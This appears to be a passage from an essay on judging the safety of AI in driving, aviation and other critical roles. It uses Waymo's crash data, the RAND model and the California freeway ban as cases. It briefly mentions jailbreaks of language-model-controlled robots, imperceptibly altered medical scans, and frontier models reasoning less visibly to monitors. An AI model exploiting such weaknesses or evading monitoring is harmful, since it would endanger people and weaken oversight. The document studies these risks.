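Reviewers therefore argue about what could justify starting at 90 percent. Conventional aviation software has been in service for decades, but even DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software that meets level A. For learned components, nobody has a long record linking the quality of a data set or a safety case to later failures in service. Applicants also have an incentive to state confident priors, and may count the same test results twice, once to form the prior and again to update it.

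Supporters of Bayesian methods can answer that ignoring prior evidence is also a choice, because it treats a carefully engineered system with an independent backup like any untested program. They are right, but this doesn't establish what the prior should be. A regulator could ask applicants to repeat the calculation with a range of priors, and be wary of any claim that holds only under the most optimistic one.

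### The largest service record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that they had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 percent. That implies about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

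| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts and intervals in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates. They treat the human benchmark as exactly known, so they reflect only random variation in the number of Waymo crashes. They also assume that crashes are independent, but cars that share software can fail at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the street at once.

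The reduction in serious crashes has grown with each recent update. In March, Waymo (2026) reported a 92 percent reduction over 170 million miles. By June, Waymo (2026) was reporting 94 percent over 220 million, or 47 fewer crashes. All three updates are consistent with about three serious crashes, so the percentage seems to have risen because the cars drove another 100 million miles without adding to that count. Some of the rise may be due to reporting delays, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it and lists the severity as unknown until the report arrives.

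Waymo calculates the benchmark from police records of crashes in the counties where it operates and official estimates of the miles people drive there. It leaves out freeways and includes only passenger vehicles. It counts the vehicles involved rather than the crashes, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, while Waymo's own total goes up by one each time one of its cars is in a crash. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since people crash more per mile in dense areas.

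For crashes with any injury, Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for the 32 percent that people never report to the police. This raises the benchmark by nearly half, and without it the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo does not make this adjustment for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate the reduction slightly. The data on its own crashes come from federally required reports, which include crashes in which another driver was at fault.

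Peer reviewers have examined the method and some earlier results in three papers in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2024) built the benchmarks. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied them to 7.1 million miles of driving (2024) and 56.7 million (2025). Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, is a co-author of all three papers. The figures for 271 million miles extend the same method but appear on Waymo's website, not in a journal.

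### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that would or might have been reported, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 percent lower (confidence interval 60 to 75 percent) than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas.

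This method relies on mileage figures from Waymo and on the researchers' judgement of the companies' crash narratives, many of which were vague or partly blacked out. The researchers counted every crash they classed as "maybe" reportable against the cars. Police were involved in 68 percent of the crashes classed as reportable, 42 percent of the "maybe" cases and 16 percent of those classed as not reportable, so the judgements reflect a real difference between the crashes.

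The IIHS found an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82 percent, but their benchmarks for San Francisco differ widely. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS's is 1.27. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap. Most of the rest is probably geographic, since Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts its cars use and the IIHS averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's reduction for San Francisco is 90 percent, and the IIHS figures give 76 percent. The choice of benchmark therefore changes the size of the advantage considerably, but Waymo's injury crash rate was lower than the human rate in all four cities the IIHS studied.

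In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), institute president David Harkey concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He adds that the current data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

Waymo's results do not show whether other companies' cars are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise, a rival that later closed, had a higher crash rate than Waymo in San Francisco, but it had data from only about two million driverless miles across both companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company because it compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Its results are in the same direction as Waymo's for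 intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but they cannot show how often any company's cars crash.

### What the critics dispute

Several researchers interviewed for *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) were not convinced that robotaxis are safer. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and wanted controlled experiments. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. The IIHS study, published six months after the article, addresses part of Liu's complaint.

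Liu also objected that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Others point out that the cars use only roads the company has mapped, as Quartz reported in July 2026. Excluding freeways from both the Waymo and human data removes only some of this problem. Teoh and colleagues found that 48 percent of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. A proper correction would require mileage by speed limit, which nobody has. The results are good evidence about the streets where Waymo operates and much weaker evidence about rural highways or snow.

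Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that Waymo's cars drive about half their California miles with nobody inside. If they carry one passenger the rest of the time, they average half an occupant, while a taxi that has a passenger half the time averages one and a half, including the driver. Koopman would therefore expect a third as much harm to occupants even if Waymo's cars drove no better. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by 82 percent, as much as injury crashes did. That reply is convincing for crashes in general, but serious injuries fell by 95 percent, and empty seats could explain part of the additional drop.

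Waymo's cars are also newer than most. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

Cummings has asked how much the remote staff who assist the cars contribute to the cars' safety record. Waymo had TÜV SÜD, a German safety company, audit its remote assistance programme, and the audit found that the programme followed industry practice. Such an audit does not measure how many crashes the staff prevent. The crash figures describe the whole service, including lidar, radar, maps and human help, so a certification engineer can infer little from them about how often any one learned component fails.

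The sharpest disputes are over results based on the fewest crashes. A July 2026 report by a Hunter College research programme and the group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes with death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026) replied in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that one of the three Waymo crashes behind this figure began when a Tesla driver travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco. One of those cars then bumped an empty, stationary Waymo. Without this crash, the ratio would fall to 1.0, but excluding it is fair only if crashes in which ride-hail drivers were stationary and blameless are excluded too. Even with all three crashes included, the 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from about 0.3 to 4.4, so the report's figure cannot show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous.

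Fault is a separate matter. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an outside review of 78 crash reports from August 2025 to March 2026, many of which involved human drivers hitting Waymo's cars. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes. Both reviews rely on accounts Waymo wrote.

### Why the record cannot settle deaths

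Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a simple calculation for Zipper. Waymo had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, though it was not directly responsible for either. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death, so Waymo's record looks worse than average.

However, this compares the number of fatal crashes involving a Waymo with a number of deaths, and a fatal crash between two cars counts as two involvements even if only one person dies. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles of human driving, again excluding freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have had 2.8 involvements in 127 million miles, so Waymo's two would be slightly better than average.

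Both comparisons are uncertain. With two crashes, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, or from roughly a seventh of the national death rate to more than four times it. Over the full 271 million miles, one would expect about three deaths at the national rate, or six fatal-crash involvements at the IIHS rate. Even if Waymo had been in no further fatal crashes by June 2026, a fleet that matched the IIHS rate would still have had about a 6 percent chance of being in two or fewer. Six is probably too high, because Waymo's cars spend so much of their time on slow streets.

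Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles, which Waymo would reach in about eight years at its present pace. Koopman would also restart the count after each major software update.

Zipper concluded that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than one with a human driver. The Argument published a reply titled *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. The reply is more convincing about injury crashes on the streets Waymo serves, especially since the IIHS study, but Zipper is still right to be cautious about deaths.

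Aviation is much further from having enough evidence. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 14 million hours. If no catastrophic failure had occurred in that time, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 2 per 10 million hours, which is about 200 times higher than the rate allowed for an aircraft's most dangerous failure conditions.

### What simulation and near misses can add

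Simulation can get more out of each mile by concentrating on rare situations. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked car once in every million miles. Engineers can simulate 10,000 versions of that scene, and if the car hits no one, the rule of three puts its failure rate at no more than 3 in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives

10⁻⁶ × 3 × 10⁻⁴ = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile

or at most three such collisions in 10 billion miles, which no road test could show. The result depends on how closely the simulated children and sensors resemble real ones, and on how well the engineers know the frequency of the scene. It also covers only situations that somebody thought to include.

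Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put their software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software does not repeat people's fatal mistakes. But crashes caused by human drivers don't include the mistakes that only a machine would make. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car then drove 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian trapped beneath it, which a human driver would be unlikely to do.

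Near misses and minor collisions are common enough to measure quickly. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board and simulates what would have happened if an operator had not taken over. Waymo considered that mileage enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions, but detecting differences in severe collisions would require more miles.

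Using minor events to predict severe ones requires a stable ratio between the two, and a machine may not have the same ratio as people. Waymo's cars reduced all injury crashes by 82 percent. The same reduction in serious crashes would have left about 10, but the cars had 3. A prediction based on all injury crashes would therefore have been too pessimistic, but for a different system or kind of crash it could as easily be too optimistic.

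Near misses are more dependable for finding particular faults. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Passing a stopped bus injures no one when no child is crossing, so a regulator who looked only at crash rates could have missed the fault until a child was hurt.

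## Whether being safer than people is enough, and what waiting costs

Even a regulator who knew exactly how often driverless cars crash would still have to decide what crash rate is acceptable. Some reviewers ask whether the machine causes less harm on average than people do. Others want it to meet a fixed limit, regardless of how people perform. A third group will not accept a machine that makes dangerous mistakes a competent person would avoid. A fleet that crashes far less often than people but drives past stopped school buses would pass on average harm and fail on competence.

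### Better than the average person

The case for judging machines by average harm is that waiting for better ones could lose lives. Mark Rosekind, then head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, pointed out in 2016 that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before. In a speech quoted in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), he asked, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?" On this view, a machine that would kill fewer people than human drivers over the same miles should be allowed to drive, even if its fatal mistakes are nothing like human ones. Waymo appeals to this standard when it answers critics with its crash statistics.

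The average driver is a fairly low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose impaired drivers cover 2 percent of the miles and cause 30 percent of the deaths. Everyone else then has a death rate of

0.70 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.71 times the average

A car that was 10 percent safer than average would be about 26 percent more dangerous than a sober driver. The country would gain if drunk drivers switched to it, but a careful driver who switched would be worse off.

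Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, accepts human drivers as a starting point but wants a much bigger safety margin as fleets grow. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes him as saying that a company that expands has "gotta be magnitudes safer". One order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer serious ones, which are reductions by factors of about 5.6 and 20. It would therefore meet a tenfold standard for serious crashes but not for injury crashes, and it would not meet a hundredfold standard for either.

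### A fixed target

Aviation regulators hold flight control systems to a fixed limit instead of comparing them with pilots. The FAA's one-in-a-billion limit applies however often pilots err, and the pilots' organisations want AI held to the same standard. Many safety functions have no human equivalent to compare against. No person could do the job of a reactor's automatic shutdown system, for example. With a fixed limit, designers also know what to aim for before they build anything, and they can divide the limit among the parts of a system, as Pai did for the runway sign alert.

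For cars, the two approaches can lead to similar targets. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death in 3.2 million hours, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. British officials set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all of an aircraft's catastrophic system failures combined. A driverless car that caused deaths at that rate would be about three times as safe as the average driver, a less demanding target than Reimer's. If regulators instead applied the limit of 10⁻⁹ to the whole car, it would have to be about 300 times as safe. How strict a fixed target is therefore depends on the number and what it covers, and someone still has to decide what risk is tolerable for cars.

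### No mistakes that a competent person would avoid

Driving examiners fail a learner who drives past a stopped school bus, even if the learner has never had a crash. Other people on the road depend on this competence. A road crew can work behind a row of plastic cones because drivers know what the cones mean, and a police officer can step into a junction because drivers stop for a raised hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, applies the same idea to robotaxis, noting that people are far from perfect drivers but stop fairly reliably when the police tell them to.

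Engineers have good reason to care about such mistakes even before they hurt anyone, because the whole fleet may share a software fault, whereas a driver's lapse of attention affects one car.

A strict version of this standard would be impossible to meet. Any machine that works differently from a person will sometimes fail differently, and a reviewer who rejected it for that alone would be ignoring the human mistakes it avoids. Competent people also occasionally drive into closed lanes. A more reasonable version would require the developer to find the dangerous mistakes, fix them and show that the fixes work.

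### The RAND model

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves, another RAND researcher, tried to work out the consequences of insisting on near-perfect automated cars. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They ran the comparison under 500 sets of assumptions about how fast people would replace their cars, how fast automated ones would improve, how much more people would drive once they had them, and whether ordinary cars would get safer too.

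RAND published two of the scenarios in detail.

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, against the average driver | 10% safer | About 90% safer |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | At launch |
| Cars drive 80% of all US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that researchers found releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the conditions they tried over 15 years, and in all of them over 30 years. They estimated that early release would save thousands more lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30.

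The arithmetic for any one year is simple:

lives saved = deaths without the cars × share of miles they drive × their safety advantage

About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If self-driving cars drove 5 percent of the miles and were 10 percent safer than human drivers, they would save 185 lives a year. If they drove 80 percent of the miles and were 90 percent safer, they would save about 26,600.

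In a simplified version of the two scenarios, deaths without the cars stay at 37,000 a year, and the cars' share of the miles and their safety rise in straight lines between the dates in the table. Early release then saves about 777,000 lives by 2070, and waiting saves about 400,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, which include growth in travel, but the ratio between them is nearly the same. Only about 53,000 of the 777,000 lives, or 7 percent, are saved before 2035, and the rest are saved once the cars are already 90 percent safer. Early release saves more lives mainly because the slow process of replacing cars starts sooner.

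This means that the cars' safety at launch barely affects the result. If they began 10 percent *more* dangerous than the average driver and still became 90 percent safer by 2035, early release would save only about 5,600 fewer lives. Few people would accept that as a reason to sell cars that drive worse than people do, so they must care about more than the number of lives saved.

The rate of improvement matters far more. Suppose the early cars never became more than 10 percent safer, while a stricter rule produced cars that were 90 percent safer in 2040. Early release would then save about 89,000 lives and waiting about 400,000. So the finding that early release always saves more lives in the long run holds only if the early cars keep getting much better.

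RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, which develops autonomous vehicles, and said that neither the spouse nor the spouse's employers had influenced the report. The report was peer reviewed, and readers can check its main result with the arithmetic above, so the connection is a small concern compared with the report's assumptions.

### What has happened since 2017

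Neither scenario came true. In 2020 nobody could buy a car that drove itself everywhere and was 10 percent safer than a person. Companies instead ran their own self-driving taxis in a few cities. Waymo now drives about 4 million miles a week, while Americans drive roughly 3 trillion a year, so its share is less than a hundredth of 1 percent. In the simplified early-release scenario, self-driving cars would account for 12 percent of miles by now. The cars were harder to build than the scenario assumed. Regulators did not cause most of the delay by insisting on perfection, since the federal guidelines in 2017 were voluntary.

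The robotaxis that have arrived also seem to be much more than 10 percent safer, at least for injury crashes on the streets Waymo serves. And regulators can approve them for one kind of road and forbid them on another, rather than only allowing or banning them outright. They can also reverse a decision, because the company owns the cars and can alter all of them within days. A regulator with those powers risks less by starting early than one who approves a car for sale to the public. It can also wait on one kind of road without giving up the benefits on the others.

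### Replies to the cost-of-waiting argument

Kalra herself warned that a public backlash against a crash, even one involving a fairly safe car, could "grind the industry to a halt" and cause more deaths than waiting. She therefore thought the right safety level for release probably lay somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In the simplified scenario, assuming sales later resumed at the same slow pace, a halt after a crash in 2020 would have had to last until about 2035 to erase the whole advantage of early release.

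Experience so far suggests that a backlash can destroy a company more easily than an industry. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) gives the example of Cruise, which lost its permission to run driverless cars in California after the 2023 dragging accident and later closed. Waymo went on to operate in 15 metropolitan areas. Nobody has yet seen how the public would react to a series of deaths caused by one software fault.

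Another objection is that early release endangers people who have not consented to the risk. A passenger chooses to ride in a robotaxi, but nearby cyclists and road workers do not choose to be exposed to it. Defenders of early release can answer that human drivers also endanger people without their consent, and that the people who would die during a delay did not agree to the delay. This answer is strong if everyone becomes safer, but much weaker if total deaths fall while some group faces more danger than before, because a national total does not show who bears the risk.

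Critics can also question whether putting more cars on the road makes them improve faster, as RAND's account of the study assumes. The assumption was natural in 2017, when developers had small fleets with safety drivers and improved their software largely by using data from the miles it drove. Waymo has since reached its present safety record with a few thousand cars, along with simulation and closed-course tests, so mass sales were not necessary. But RAND's conclusion depends less on this assumption than one might expect. If developers could have made the cars 90 percent safer by 2035 without selling any, and sales had begun then, the simplified version would still show only about 533,000 lives saved, against 777,000 with early release, because drivers take decades to replace their cars.

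Putting a system into service reveals faults that testing missed, but those faults may not be quick to fix, as Waymo found with its freeway driving in 2026.

### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars had driven past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May seven of its cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

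According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, which meant sending them new software. The update was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. All the cars had the software by 29 June. The filing says freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, while press reports put the return of the freeway service in late July.

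The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers, citing the later recall documents, counts eight cases of cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

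The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the order became public six days later. The department called the freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering places where people were working, despite the earlier restrictions and fixes. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, though it continued to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

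On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. The second recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November.

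Waymo had no final remedy for the closed lanes when Rivers wrote on 30 November, so its cars stayed off freeways. They still carry passengers on ordinary streets, providing more than half a million rides a week. To return to freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating domain, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department has not said how long its review will take.

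### How one fleet earns opposite verdicts

Waymo pointed out that the Route 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it cited its crash record. Potter reports that the company also called the incidents "largely isolated". The DMV argued that the same mistake had recurred after Waymo tried to correct it. By Waymo's own count there were eleven entries in 40 days, which is hard to call isolated, especially after a recall for the same fault.

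Someone who judges by average harm could still side with Waymo. Entries into closed lanes that hurt nobody don't count as injury crashes, so even hundreds of them would leave the 82 percent reduction unchanged. Someone who judges by competence would side with the DMV, because a driver who repeatedly enters roadworks is dangerous even if no workers have been hurt so far.

A fall in total deaths can conceal a rise among one group. Suppose that human drivers on some stretch of freeway would kill 98 people in vehicles and 2 road workers, and that a driverless fleet covering the same miles would kill 12 people in vehicles and 8 road workers. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 20, but deaths among road workers would rise fourfold. Two regulators could read these figures correctly and still disagree. One who counts lives would approve the fleet, but one with a duty to protect the workers would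 want the fault that endangers them fixed first.

In the real dispute, however, the crash figures are weaker evidence for Waymo than they seem. They leave out freeways and stop at the end of June 2026, so they don't show that the cars were safer than people on freeways in November. The DMV's evidence doesn't show whether the cars enter closed lanes more often than people do, which would require the number of entries per freeway mile for both.

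The order was reasonable even without that comparison, mainly because the earlier fix had failed. When a fault returns after a recall, it shows that the company's tests did not reveal whether the repair had worked, which is a reason to doubt its assurances about other repairs. NHTSA is now investigating whether Waymo's fix for a school bus fault also failed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its red lights were still flashing, and that all the affected cars had received new software. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo had deployed that update.

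The freeway ban could itself lead to more injuries if Waymo's cars are safer than people on freeways overall. Some people who would have taken a robotaxi on the freeway will drive themselves instead, and others will take a longer route through city streets. The DMV limited this risk by barring the cars only from the roads where the fault had appeared. It did not have to decide whether Waymo's cars are safe in general, so a reviewer could accept both the company's good record on city streets and the ban on freeways.

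### The dispute over autonomous weapons

The risks of delay and of unreliability conflicted more sharply in a February 2026 dispute between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US defense department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department wanted to use the models "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but wrote that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. He said he had offered to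 work with the department on improving reliability, but that it had not accepted. The department threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which would bar defence contractors from using its software. Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war, replied that Amodei wanted "to personally control" the US military, an objection that concerns who should decide how the models are used, not whether they are reliable enough.

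Amodei's objection is partly that, without proper oversight, these weapons cannot be relied on to show the judgement of competent people, in this case trained troops. But the statement gives no error rate for the models and does not specify how reliable they would have to be. The department could reasonably ask for both, because without them nobody can tell when the delay should end. Amodei could reply that whoever wants to let a machine decide to kill should first show how often it picks the wrong target.

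## How rapid change in AI methods unsettles the judgement

Anthropic has released much stronger models since February 2026, when Amodei judged frontier models too unreliable for autonomous weapons. He may still be right, but nobody can tell from his February statement. Nuclear engineers rarely face this problem, because their equipment changes slowly. Hansen reported for the trade site MeriTalk that the nuclear regulators' joint paper describes the pace of AI as "somewhat antithetical" to their industry's methodical way of making changes.

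Rapid change makes readiness harder to judge in three ways. Expert verdicts go out of date, and test results stop applying when a developer retrains the model. Models also learn to do much harder tasks while remaining far too unreliable for safety-critical use, so this progress may have little bearing on safety.

### When a verdict goes out of date

The National Academies committee called its work a snapshot of the end of 2024. Reviewers who cite it now are relying on evidence nearly two years old. The committee expected new methods and new hazards to appear after publication.

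Some of the committee's findings will last longer than others. A benchmark score can be obsolete within months, but the finding that nobody can check a novelty detector's assumptions before deployment would still hold for a more accurate network.

The committee's verdict on general-purpose models, which it calls foundation models, is harder to classify. It thought their breadth of knowledge could help where conditions vary a lot, but found that their performance "falls short of safety standards". It gave four main reasons: the models generate false information, give users the answers they want to hear, are open to manipulation, and are too large for engineers to trace an output to its cause.

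The committee's National Academies chapter on risks gives an example of hallucination, a medical summary that contained made-up information. It also notes that specialised training and careful prompting improved results, and that models could help to find errors. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead her organisation's capability index, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for employees. This 2026 evidence doesn't isolate hallucination, but it is a reason to keep checking the best models' work. A false answer does little harm if a program can check and reject it, as with a mathematical proof, but an operator who asks a model why a pump has stopped has no such program.

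Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, looks more treatable than it did. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents had reduced ten measurable failures, including sycophancy, in small open models, but they did not show the same for the largest models. The risk also depends on the system's role. A pedestrian detector has no user to please, whereas a control-room assistant could agree with a tired operator who thinks an alarm is false.

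Manipulation remains a serious objection. People can get past a language model's safeguards with carefully worded requests, which is known as jailbreaking. Pappas, the committee's chair, helped demonstrate this on robots and self-driving vehicles controlled by language models. Other researchers made a model misdiagnose medical scans by altering them in ways that radiologists could not see. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which suggests that the company had not solved the problem.

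Researchers have made some progress in looking inside models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. This is a step towards tracing errors to their causes, but a certification engineer could not yet use it to show that a particular fault is gone. Meanwhile, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves engineers less to read.

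The committee's verdict therefore still holds for roles in which a wrong answer could kill, although the reasons for it now vary more with the role. Cybersecurity agencies from several countries took a similar position in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), their guidance on AI in the industrial control systems that run facilities such as power stations and waterworks. They advised that AI such as large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own.

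This guidance is also a year old, so reviewers should check whether its reason still applies. It does, because the agencies were worried about reliability, not any particular model's score. To overturn their advice, someone would need a credible upper limit on how often a model makes a dangerous decision, and a higher benchmark score doesn't provide one.

### Why retraining can undo earlier tests

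Engineers who retrain a network cannot work out which other behaviour they need to test again, whereas a programmer who edits one function can. The training algorithm adjusts weights that the network uses for many kinds of input, so retraining it to handle snow can change how it handles low sun.

An average score can hide new failures introduced by retraining. Suppose a detector fails in 20 of 10,000 test scenes before retraining and in 10 afterwards, but 4 of those 10 are scenes the old version got right. The failure rate has halved, but if the four new failures involve pedestrians at dusk, the new version could be more dangerous than the old one.

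The same thing can happen to a service record. Imagine that a company runs 1,000 driverless shuttles around the clock, and that they complete 3 million hours in 125 days without a dangerous failure. By the rule of three, the company can claim a rate of no more than one failure in a million hours. It then retrains the network to cope with snow and installs the new version in every shuttle. After one day without failure, the new version has a record of 24,000 hours, which supports a limit of

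3 ÷ 24,000 = 1 failure in 8,000 hours

This is 125 times weaker than the old claim, and the company would have to go 125 days without an update to match it. If the company releases a new version every six weeks, each version completes only about a million hours, so its own record can never support a limit below about three failures per million hours.

Together, those clean records are weak evidence of how well the company makes updates. Ten updates without a dangerous failure would establish, with 95 percent confidence, only that at most about 26 percent of its updates are bad enough to show a failure within six weeks.

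To carry over some of the old record, the company needs grounds for believing that the new version is no worse. It could replay fleet recordings through both versions. If they make the same decision in all but 2,000 of a million recorded situations, engineers can concentrate on those 2,000. But if the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the drivers behind would have reacted differently. The recording cannot show how, so engineers then need a simulator. The recordings will also contain few of the rare scenes where retraining is most likely to have done unnoticed damage.

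Evidence about unchanged parts, such as the brakes, carries over more easily. A laser-based monitor also works as before, but its record of preventing accidents may not hold, because a worse network would send it more dangerous paths to catch.

New driving then has to supply the rest of the evidence, and some faults show up much sooner than others. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that retraining did no harm, and thinks any fault from retraining would cause a dangerous failure once in 1,000 hours. One day of driving by the whole fleet without such a failure would practically rule that fault out. If the fault would cause a failure only once in 100,000 hours, the same day would raise the assessor's confidence from 90 to just 92 percent, and reaching 99 percent would take about ten such days.

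The company could protect passengers by trying the update on 20 shuttles first. They would complete 3,000 hours in about six days, enough to expose most of the more frequent faults. Looking for the rarer faults with the same shuttles would take most of two years. A small trial is therefore a good way to catch gross errors, but it cannot justify the safety claim that the old fleet's record supported.

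### Updates that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve some updates to a device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without applying again. Congress made this law in December 2022.

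The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) calls for three documents. One of the agency's example devices is software that analyses X-rays to check the placement of a feeding tube. If its manufacturer wanted to add images from new makes of X-ray machine, the plan might look like this.

| Part of the plan | What it covers | Feeding tube example |
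|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The planned changes and the performance they should reach | Retrain on images from two more makes of machine |
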